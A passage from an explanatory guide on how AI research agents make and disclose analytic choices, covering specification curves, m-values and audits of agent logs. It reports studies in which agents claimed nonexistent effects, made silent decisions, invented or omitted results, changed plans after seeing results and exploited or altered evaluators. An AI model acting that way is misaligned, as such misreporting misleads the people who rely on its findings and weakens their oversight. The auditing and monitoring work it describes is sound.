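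Leaving the decisions to the agent wouldn't remove the motive to find a particular result either. The agents that Gunsilius and colleagues tested reported effects that didn't exist, even though nobody intervened after the first prompt.

A principal who hopes for a particular result can also have good reasons to overrule the agent. In the hospital study, the agent's default leaves out late cancellations. The manager might want to include them because clinics can't fill an appointment that a patient cancels an hour beforehand. That reason holds whether or not the reminders seem to work, whereas "the effect is clearer this way" depends on the result. The agent should ask for a reason, follow the decision if it is defensible, and also report the result under its own default. If the principal tells it to leave out that second result, the agent should refuse, because without it readers couldn't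 see what difference the decision made.

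## Running every defensible analysis instead of asking

When several options are defensible and answer the same question, the agent can run them all and report every result. This takes computing time instead of the principal's time. It also makes it harder for the agent, or a principal who wants a particular result, to pick the most favourable analysis. Someone still has to decide which options to include and how to interpret conflicting results.

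### How a specification curve works

A *specification curve* shows the results of all defensible specifications in order of size. Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson proposed the method in *Specification Curve* (2015) and published a later version as *Specification curve analysis* (2020). They include a specification only if it meets three conditions:

1. It is consistent with the theory behind the claim.
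2. It is likely to be statistically valid.
3. It does not duplicate another specification. For example, log(x + 1) and log(x + 1.1) are nearly the same, so only one of them belongs in the set.

Take the hospital study of text-message reminders. Suppose a random draw decided which patients got reminders, and the manager has already told the agent not to count late cancellations as missed (the numbers are again invented). Three choices remain:

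- *Appointments that the clinic moved.* The agent can leave them out or count them on their new date.
- *Past attendance.* It can make no adjustment, adjust for the number of appointments each patient missed last year, or adjust for the share they missed.
- *Appointments with no attendance record.* It can leave them out or impute them from the patient's age and past attendance.

The agent also considers adjusting for whether the patient phoned the clinic that week, but rejects this as invalid because a reminder might prompt the call. That leaves 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 specifications. The table shows how much reminders reduced missed appointments, in percentage points. The standard error is 1.2 without adjustment and 1.1 with it.

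| Moved appointments | Missing records | No adjustment | Number missed | Share missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave out | Leave out | 3.0 | 2.8 | 2.7 |
| Leave out | Impute | 2.5 | 2.3 | 2.2 |
| Count | Leave out | 2.2 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Count | Impute | 1.7 | 1.5 | 1.4 |

The agent plots these estimates on the curve from 1.4 to 3.0 and marks below each one the options that produced it, so a reader can see which choices matter. All 12 estimates favour reminders, and the median is 2.2. Only the six that leave out moved appointments are significant at the 5% level. The other two choices shift the estimate but don't change whether it is significant.

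The last step is a joint test of whether the 12 results together are compatible with no effect. The agent shuffles the reminder labels between patients, much like the tutoring labels in the blinded checks, reruns all 12 specifications, and repeats this 1,000 times. If 40 of the shuffled datasets give a median at least 2.2 points from zero, the joint p-value is 0.04. Counting the significant results in the real data alone isn't enough, because all 12 analyses use the same patients and a lucky draw would affect them all. The agent can compare that count across the shuffled datasets instead of the median, as long as it chooses which to use before seeing the real data. Without random assignment, it has to resample from a version of the data with the estimated effect removed.

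The joint test works even if some specifications give misleading p-values. Simonsohn and colleagues simulated data with no effect and analysed it with regressions that assumed the wrong distribution. Each regression gave a false positive over 40% of the time, while the joint test did so about 5% of the time. The test can't correct a bias that all the specifications share, such as an unmeasured difference between the groups.

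Simonsohn and colleagues applied the method to a study claiming that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people because people take them less seriously. They ran 1,728 specifications, which gave estimates from one fewer death to 12 more. Most had the predicted sign, but only 37 (2%) were significant in that direction, about as many as chance alone would produce. The journal had published four critiques of the original study, each arguing for a different specification. Simonsohn and colleagues point out that nearly 1,700 specifications could have supported such a critique, and 37 could have supported a reply defending the result.

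### An assessment of ten published studies

Few studies include a specification curve because a human has to think of all these options and code them. Gao and Xiao gave the work to agents in their assessment of ten published studies. One agent reproduces the published result. Another lists every option it can think of, including ones it suspects are wrong. A third rates each option as valid, questionable or invalid, selects the most consequential choices, and fixes the method of inference before any estimates exist. A fourth runs the grid of specifications and a fifth checks the code, so no agent reviews its own work. Two more look up what the original paper said about the decisive choices and write the report.

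The agents listed 1,857 options and rated 281 invalid. They produced 1,755 estimates. Each paper took two to five hours of agent time and cost $28 to $96. The table gives the share of specifications with the published sign, the share that also had p below 0.05, and the choice or check that mattered most. Two figures in a cell refer to two outcomes (study D) or two separate analyses (study F).

| Study | Published sign | Supports the conclusion | What decided it |
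|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 30% | Which control variables to include |
| B | 72% | 9% | Clustering at the level of treatment |
| C | 95% | 3% | Clustering at the level of treatment |
| D | 99% / 40% | 78% / 7% | A subsample that depended on the treatment |
| E | 22% | 0% | Using already-treated units as the comparison |
| F | 100% / 68% | 67% / 20% | The functional form of the treatment in the second analysis |
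| G | 95% | 17% | A data-cleaning rule, and inference with few clusters |
| H | 77% | 0% | Randomization inference |
| I | 64% | 10% | Allowing for different trends in the two groups |
| J | 93% | 47% | A check for effects before the treatment |

The direction of the effect mostly stayed the same, but its significance often did not. Study J shows why the share of supporting specifications isn't enough by itself. Nearly half of its specifications supported the conclusion, but 90 of those 91 also found an "effect" before the treatment, so something other than the treatment was probably responsible.

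The joint test can also depend on a choice. All 216 specifications for study A had the published sign, and the joint p-value was 0.035. Before the code review, the p-value was 0.09 because the agents had built the no-effect comparison from dates closer to the real policy change. The reviewer objected that most of those comparisons overlapped with the real change. The correction was reasonable, but another model later rejected this kind of test for study A altogether.

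Humans chose the papers, reviewed a configuration file before each run, and checked the final reports. The file records the research question, the published conclusion, the exact estimates to reproduce, and the data the agents may use. Gao and Xiao call it the most consequential human input. In study D, for example, support is 78% if the first outcome is the headline claim and 7% if the second one is. The agents were good at finding errors in the code. Their reviews found five that made results untrustworthy and 41 other major problems, including an invalid procedure that one agent had labelled a randomization test. The agents caught the most substantive errors before the humans looked at the same files.

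The assessment also tested the papers' claims of robustness, and in five of the ten the data contradicted an explicit assurance. One paper stated that clustering at the level of treatment did not change the results, but every headline specification lost significance when the agents clustered that way. Choices that authors had explained and defended often held up better. An agent that calls a result robust should therefore list the alternatives it ran and their results.

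Only five of the ten papers were a random draw, so these shares are weak evidence about published research in general. Gao and Xiao's study covers 324 papers and uses a looser threshold of p below 0.10. On average, 25% of the specifications supported the published claim, and only 12 of 306 claims held in all of their specifications. In 16% of the papers, one choice decided the result, meaning the claim held in at least half of the specifications under one option and at most a tenth under another.

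Some of that apparent fragility probably comes from the reanalysis. The agents had to rebuild most of the datasets and reproduced only 42% of the main estimates. Among the claims they did reproduce, average support was 41%. The agents also excluded some of the authors' own options as invalid, but this explains little, since restoring them raised average support in those papers only from 23% to 26%.

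### The m-value and the Agentic Bootstrap

A specification curve also shows whether a reported result is typical or lies at one end. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou turn this into a number, the *m-value* (short for multiverse value):

m = 2 × min(L, U)

- L is the share of defensible analyses with a result at or below the reported one
- U is the share with a result at or above it

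If 20 of 1,000 analyses give a result at least as high as the reported one, the m-value is 2 × 0.02 = 0.04. The m-value, unlike a p-value, measures how unusual a result is among other analyses of the same data. It needs a large set of analyses. With the hospital's 12 specifications, even the highest estimate has an m-value of 2 × 1/12 = 0.17.

Miao and colleagues obtain the set with a procedure they call the *Agentic Bootstrap*. It extends their experiment with opposing beliefs by adding agents with no stated belief and keeping every specification the agents try, including those they would never have reported. Other agents then repair or reject flawed analyses. For the immigration question, 60 runs cost about $100 and produced about 6,000 specifications, of which 4,392 passed review.

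They then compared 897 analyses by 42 human teams with this set, using each analysis's z-statistic. Of the human analyses, 13.5% fell in the most extreme 5% of the set, compared with the 5% expected if they were typical. Another comparison found 1.8% in the most extreme 1%. Among statistically significant analyses, 40% of the human ones fell in the most extreme 5%, compared with 17% of the agents'.

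Miao and colleagues consider this consistent with substantial selective reporting, but there are other possible explanations. About 20% of the human analyses used a type of model that none of the agents used, which may be part of why they look extreme. The agents' analyses had also been through a review that repaired faulty standard errors, and the human ones had not. A team that ignored clustering would get a standard error that is too small and an extreme z-statistic, even if it had run only one analysis.

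The m-values don't seem to depend much on which model generates the set. When Miao and colleagues rebuilt it with GPT-5.4, 93% of the human analyses stayed on the same side of the 0.05 line. But a small m-value doesn't show that an analysis is wrong. If most analysts use a biased method, an analyst who uses a better one will be an outlier.

### What can go wrong with a large grid

The agents may leave out options that humans would use. In the 150-agent pilot, none chose the approach that 58% of human teams had taken. Such omissions can make a result look more robust than it is. When a second company's model repeated the assessment of study I, it never proposed allowing for different trends, and support rose from 10% to 46%. Gao and Xiao recommend combining lists from several models. The two models agreed on the validity of 74% of the options for how to estimate an effect, but on only 60%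 of those for what to measure and in whom. Another model's opinion is therefore least likely to settle the choices that most need a principal's decision.

Including too many options can be just as misleading. In *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse*, Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021) consider an analysis with five choices, each with two options, one of them clearly better. Only one of the 2⁵ = 32 specifications (3%) uses the better option every time. With three options per choice, only one in 243 (0.4%) uses the best option every time. The median result across such a grid therefore mostly reflects analyses that include at least one inferior option.

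They demonstrate the problem with simulated data on 300 people, in which inflammation has a true direct effect of 0.20 on depression. They combined 19 ways of measuring inflammation, 16 sets of covariates and four rules for outliers, which gave 1,216 specifications. The median estimate was 0.01, and only 27% of the estimates were significant, some in each direction. A reader would probably have concluded there was no effect.

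Much of the damage came from adjusting for fatigue, which in this simulation is a result of both inflammation and depression. The adjustment in effect compares people who are equally tired. Among them, those with little inflammation are more likely to be tired because of depression, so the adjustment creates a spurious negative relationship between inflammation and depression. After removing the unjustified options, Del Giudice and Gangestad split the remaining 12 specifications into two grids of six, one for researchers who think fatigue is a result of depression and one for those who think it is a cause, because they could not determine from the data which view was right.

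Del Giudice and Gangestad call huge grids of analyses that hide true effects "black holes". Their size makes them look authoritative, but also makes the few analyses that matter hard to find. An agent is especially likely to create such a grid because it can produce thousands of specifications for a few dollars. It should give a reason for every option it includes.

Even in a well-chosen grid, the share of specifications that support a claim is not the probability that the claim is true. Suppose the hospital agent adds a third option, leaving out only appointments that the clinic moved by more than a week, and gets nearly the same results as when it leaves out all moved appointments. The share of significant results rises from 50% (6 of 12) to 67% (12 of 18), although the agent has learned almost nothing new.

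A low share can also mean that the study is small, or that some options discard a lot of data. Del Giudice and Gangestad mention a study that kept between 114 and 300 participants, depending on the exclusion rules. A real effect could easily be significant with 300 people and not with 114. Gao and Xiao warn against expecting a credible study's result to hold in every defensible specification, partly because authors facing that demand may report only the checks that pass.

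### When to run the alternatives and when to ask

Del Giudice and Gangestad distinguish options that are equivalent, options of which one is better, and cases where nobody knows. With the cost of running the alternatives and the principal's own values added, this gives a workable rule for agents:

| Situation | What the agent should do |
|---|---|
| One option is clearly better | Use it and record why |
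| The options answer the same question and are cheap to run | Run them all and report the whole range |
| They answer the same question but are expensive to run | Run a sample of the combinations, or change one choice at a time |
| They rest on different assumptions that the data can't test | Report a separate set of results for each assumption, and ask if the principal may know which is right |
| They answer different questions, or depend on values | Ask before seeing any results |
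| The results split | Report them all and ask the principal what the split means |

Compute is rarely a constraint for a regression, but it can be for a machine-learning experiment. If the company with the customer emails wanted to try 12 training set-ups with 20 random seeds each, it would need 240 training runs. Changing one choice at a time would reduce this 2 × 3 × 2 grid to five set-ups, but the agent would miss any effect that appears only when two choices change together. When there are too many combinations, Simonsohn and colleagues suggest running a random subset. Twenty choices with two options each give over a million specifications, but a random 1,000 are enough to estimate the share that supports a claim to within about three percentage points.

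A covariate that changes the comparison, as playing position did in the red-card study, should not be an option in the grid, because averaging the results with and without it would not answer either question.

The agent should settle the full set of analyses before it estimates any effect. A researcher can preregister a whole specification curve, just as they can a single analysis.

If the analyses lead to different conclusions, the agent should ask the principal to interpret the results, not to pick a favourite. In the hospital study, the agent could report that reminders reduced missed appointments by 1.4 to 3.0 percentage points across 12 analyses, that the joint p-value was 0.04, and that the result was significant only when the moved appointments were excluded. It could then ask the manager whether anything was unusual about those appointments.

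Suppose the manager replies that the system never sends a new reminder when a clinic moves an appointment. Leaving out moved appointments then estimates the effect of a reminder for the right date, while counting them estimates the effect of the system as the hospital runs it. The report should give both results, label each with the effect it estimates, and state that the manager explained the difference after the results were known. The manager might also want to fix the reminder system.

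## Finding decisions the agent made without asking

An agent can't escalate a choice it didn't notice, and at an approval gate a human sees only what the agent submits. The rules so far will therefore miss some choices, which may leave a trace only in the code. For *Atlas*, Suh, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 researchers and research engineers who use agents almost daily. One discovered by accident that an agent had limited a sample to 20 instead of 2,000. Another confirmed that the agent had followed the plan, and only later found an error in the code that affected the result. Participants typically spent between half an hour and three hours making sense of a single run, so a check after the run has to be quick as well as thorough.

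### From lines of code to forks

ForkSCOPE, the system that Balaji and colleagues built, uses language models to find the decisions in a set of analyses. On the red-card question, it works like this:

1. It sorts every line of a script into lines that carry out a decision, such as dropping players without photos, and lines that don't, such as loading a file.
2. It splits the report into separate claims and links each decision to the claims that describe it. A decision with no matching claim is silent. If the claim and the code disagree, the system records a mismatch.
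3. It groups decisions from different analyses into *options*. Two decisions are the same option if swapping them would not change what the analysis did, however differently the analysts worded them. When in doubt, the system keeps them apart, because a wrong merger would make analysts seem to agree when they didn't.
4. It groups options into forks by asking whether one competent analyst could do both in the same script. Averaging the two skin-tone ratings and using only the first are rivals, so they belong to the same fork. Averaging the ratings and clustering by player are compatible, so they belong to different forks. If two supposed rivals appear together in two or more analyses, the program separates them.

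A human decides the groupings that the evidence leaves unclear. Checking a single study requires only the first two steps, which cost about $1.91 per analysis. Mapping the whole collection cost $804.

### What the reports left out

Balaji and colleagues tested the system on 204 red-card analyses that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had written for Bertran and colleagues, and on 19 by human teams from the original project. The system found 3,946 decisions, or about 18 per analysis, which it grouped into 777 options and 317 forks. Between 7% and 9% of the decisions were silent, so a typical analysis had one or two.

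That rate roughly doubled when Balaji and colleagues switched the model doing the reading from Claude Opus to Claude Sonnet, and they have not established which rate is more accurate.

They also found that the system could recover about 64% of the agents' decisions and 53% of the humans' from the reports alone. The 36% of agent decisions it missed is much larger than the share of silent decisions, probably because a report can mention a decision too vaguely for a reader to reconstruct it. For example, a report might include "We adjusted for player characteristics" without listing the characteristics. When the reports described a decision, the description matched the code 92% of the time for agents and 85% for humans. The human sample is too small to show that agents report better, but humans clearly make silent decisions too.

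Seventeen of the 317 forks were *pivotal*, meaning that at least 25% of the analyses reached them and the effective number of options was above 1.5. That number is

effective options = 1 / (sum of the squared shares of each option)

If every analysis reaches a fork and the analyses split 90 to 10, the number is 1 / (0.81 + 0.01) = 1.2, so the fork is not pivotal. A 70 to 30 split gives 1.7, which is enough. The formula also counts not reaching the fork as an option, so if half of the analyses reach a fork and all make the same choice there, the number is 2 and the fork counts as pivotal. In practice, the second condition excluded only one of the 18 forks that met the first, so whether a fork counts as pivotal depends mostly on how common it is.

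The forks that affected the answer are a better guide to what matters. Balaji and colleagues fitted a model that predicted each agent's verdict from its choices. It explained 49% of the variation in verdicts, or 29% when tested on analyses it had not seen. The method for calculating standard errors contributed 11 of the 49 percentage points, nearly three times as much as any other fork. The agents' choices were often correlated, so this doesn't prove that the standard errors caused the different verdicts. But it is consistent with the tutoring trial, where clustering changed the verdict but not the estimate. A reviewer with time to check only one thing in the code should probably check how it calculates standard errors.

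However, a fixed checklist would miss many decisions. Sixty percent of the decision points that the analyses reached most often had no counterpart in the list Bertran and colleagues had drawn up. It makes sense for the auditor to list every decision in the code before going through a checklist.

### Auditing from the paper or from the logs

Luo and colleagues tested two research systems and found undisclosed subsampling and made-up data. They also measured how well a language model can detect such flaws. For each of four flaws, they assembled 200 examples, half with the flaw. They gave the auditor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, either the paper alone or the paper with the logs and code.

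| | Paper alone | Paper, logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 51.4% | 74.0% |
| Flawed projects detected | 47.0% | 78.3% |
| Sound projects wrongly flagged | 44.3% | 30.0% |

With the paper alone, the auditor did about as well as chance. The logs and code helped most in detecting leaked test data, where accuracy rose from 45.5% to 80%. Some flaws were artificial, since Luo and colleagues had to insert leaks and misused metrics by hand. Today's models would probably do better.

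The false alarms would still be a problem in practice. If only ten of 100 projects had a flaw, this auditor would catch about eight of them and wrongly flag 27 sound ones. It should therefore quote the line of code behind each flag, so a human can quickly dismiss the false ones.

The final script shows only the analysis that the agent kept. Gunsilius and colleagues examined how agents worked through data from a well-known study of minimum wages. Almost all (97.9%) ran analyses before saving any script, and 23.5% edited the final analysis after starting to write the report. An auditor who had the final script but not the log would not know whether the agent chose its method before or after seeing a result.

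The files needed to find these decisions often no longer exist. *Beyond the Text* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tried to check 188 code repositories written by research agents and could not verify 92 of them, mostly because a dataset or trained model was unavailable. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of 24 such systems, found that 83% release their code but only 38% release random seeds or run logs. The principal should have the software save the data, the code and the complete log automatically.

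### Checking the whole run for violations

The most detailed audit so far is by Siow, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *RIDAR*. They define 14 types of research integrity violation:

| Stage | Violations |
|---|---|
| Ideas | Presenting known work as new; claiming novelty without a proper search |
| Literature | Citing a source that doesn't exist, or with wrong details; citing a real source for something it doesn't support |
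| Experiments | Breaking a constraint; inventing a result; leaving out unfavourable results; designing a test that favours the conclusion; changing the design after seeing results to favour the outcome; letting test data shape the method; exploiting a weakness in the evaluator; altering the evaluator |
| Writing | Misdescribing the work; overstating a result or hiding an important limitation |

One model reads the agent's log in segments and answers 22 questions about its experiments, plans, claims and sources. A model from another company checks each accusation and looks for violations that the first one missed. Five of the questions are about plans, and they are useful for any audit:

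1. Did the agent change the plan after a bad result in a way that favours the outcome, rather than to fix a demonstrated error?
2. Did the old plan produce results that are missing from the report?
3. Did the agent record the change honestly, or rewrite the plan as if it had always been that way?
4. Does the plan set an easier problem than the one in the brief, or a comparison that the new method can't lose?
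5. Did the agent drop a planned experiment without saying so, or report it as done when it never ran?

Siow and colleagues had six combinations of model and agent software attempt 50 tasks in mathematics and machine learning. The system found 3,964 violations, an average of 13 per run, and only one of the 300 runs had none. The two types of violation in the writing stage made up 58% of the total. In one run, an agent combined several image classifiers and tested how consistently its method selected them. The agent reported that the chosen classifiers appeared in over 90% of 40 resamples, but only one of them did. Two others appeared in 62.5% and 55%, and the agent had added a fourth classifier after the test.

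The system mostly agreed with human experts. Seventeen AI researchers annotated another 60 runs. The system found 83% of the violations they marked, and 87% of its findings matched one of theirs. It was less reliable at naming the type of violation.

But the experts used the same definitions, so their agreement doesn't show that the violations were serious. The definitions are also very broad. A citation with the wrong year counts as "citation fabrication", an attempt to exploit the evaluator counts even if it failed, and admitting a problem does not by itself clear the agent. The tasks also made some violations easy, because the agents could open the test answers and exceed the stated time limits. So although 99.7% of runs had a violation, that doesn't mean nearly all the conclusions were wrong. The principal still has to apply a materiality test to each finding.

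If an agent clusters by player but leaves this out of its report, the report doesn't contradict the log, so the choice may not count as a violation. An audit should therefore look for omissions, as ForkSCOPE does, as well as false statements.

Siow and colleagues also tried correcting agents during the run. A monitor read the log as it grew, told the agent about each violation, and did not let it finish until it had reviewed the final files. Over 60 pairs of runs, the average number of violations left at the end fell 36.8%, from 14.9 to 9.4. Most of the improvement was in citations and misdescribed work, which an agent can fix by editing text. The monitor used the same questions as the audit that measured its success, so a different audit might have found a smaller improvement. In eight pairs, the corrected run ended with more violations, mostly ones that the monitor had missed.

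Correcting methodological choices early matters more than correcting citations early, because once an agent has seen the results, it can no longer choose its method without knowing them.

### Turning a silent decision into a rule

Suppose the agent in the tutoring trial also left out 60 pupils who moved between the 40 schools during the year, and didn't mention it in the report (the numbers are again invented). An auditor finds the exclusion in the script and reruns the analysis with those pupils counted in their original schools. The estimate falls from 0.12 to 0.10, a change of 0.29 standard errors. This is more than the cut-off of a quarter, so the choice is material.

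The exclusion is also hard to defend, because tutoring might have affected which pupils moved. The agent should restore the pupils, report 0.10 as the main result, and state that the first version gave 0.12. The charity then adds a rule to its next brief: "Count each pupil in the school they attended when we drew the schools. Ask before leaving out pupils for any reason not listed here."

The second sentence matters more because it also covers exclusions nobody has thought of yet. If the 60 pupils had made no difference to the estimate or its meaning, a line in the log would have been enough, since a brief can hold only so many rules.

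*ORCHID-SAGE* (Arróyave, 2026) describes a project that works this way. Claude Opus 5.5 did most of the work on a model that predicts which solid and liquid forms of a chromium–nickel alloy are stable at each temperature. An early version fixed the energy of one compound at a calculated value, and the model then predicted that compound where nobody had observed it. The protocol now requires such values to stay adjustable. It stores this rule with the result that prompted it, which makes the rule easier to drop if it no longer applies.

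*Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* describes how an agent's instructions were revised over 13 development runs and records the reason for each change. In one run, nearly half of the agent's proposed topics were about storage, caching and similar limits, apparently because its instructions had imposed such limits on the run itself. The next version of the instructions told the agent not to derive topics from those limits, and the topics changed completely. That version also pointed the agent towards societal problems, so the new rule may not have caused the change. Changing one rule at a time would make it easier to tell whether each one works.

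### A decision log that takes minutes to read

A complete record is of little use if reviewers can't find the agent's decisions in it. Suh and colleagues had 14 researchers review one agent run in a chat window and another as a tree, which showed the directions the agent had pursued, postponed and rejected. Both versions contained the same decisions, but the researchers' median rating of how clear those decisions were was 3.8 for the chat window and 6.0 for the tree. These ratings are impressions, and the study did not test whether the researchers caught more errors with the tree.

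A table is enough for most studies. As in the log of the principal's answers, each entry should state who decided and whether they had already seen a result. Arróyave's log also marks the decisions that agents made on their own. To help the reader decide what to check, the table can add what the alternative would change and where to find the code. The log for the tutoring trial might begin like this:

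| Choice | What the agent did | Who decided | Result already seen? | Effect of the alternative | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 pupils who changed schools | Left them out, then restored them | Agent, silently; the audit found it | Yes | Leaving them out raises the estimate by 0.02 | clean.R, line 58 |
| 120 missing scores | Left them out, and reported an imputed version too | Charity | No | Imputing lowers the estimate by 0.03 | clean.R, line 41 |
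| Standard errors | Clustered by school | Agent | No | Ignoring schools gives 0.05 instead of 0.07, but is invalid | model.R, line 12 |
| Outcome | Used the reading test | Charity, in the brief | No | Maths would answer a different question | model.R, line 3 |

The list of the agent's decisions should start with the material ones it made without asking, because the principal has not had a chance to consider them. Immaterial decisions can go in an appendix. With 18 decisions per analysis, the full list would take only about six minutes to read at 20 seconds each.

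The agent should log each choice as it makes it. Trehan and Chopra instructed their agent to start a new entry for every session and never to overwrite or summarise old ones, which prevents it from revising the history later. But an agent's own log will leave out the choices it didn't notice, so a separate session should compile a second list from the code. Liu and colleagues prompted a model to do this, instructing it to give an exact quotation for each choice and to separate what the report states from what only the execution record shows. They also told it not to use or predict how an alternative would affect the result, so that this couldn't influence which choices it listed. A model from another company may be a better auditor because it is less likely to take the same choices for granted.

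Software can do some of the comparison with the brief. In *LoopTitan* (2026), a study of language-model design, researchers approved a specification for each experiment. It listed the settings every run had to share and those that could vary, with a rule for each. The project recorded the agents' changes and runs and checked them against the specification. A human then has to review only the departures.

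The principal can also test the log by picking decisions at random from the script and checking that each has an entry. If the log omits 8% of the decisions, checking five decisions gives a 34% chance of finding an omission, and checking 20 gives an 81% chance.
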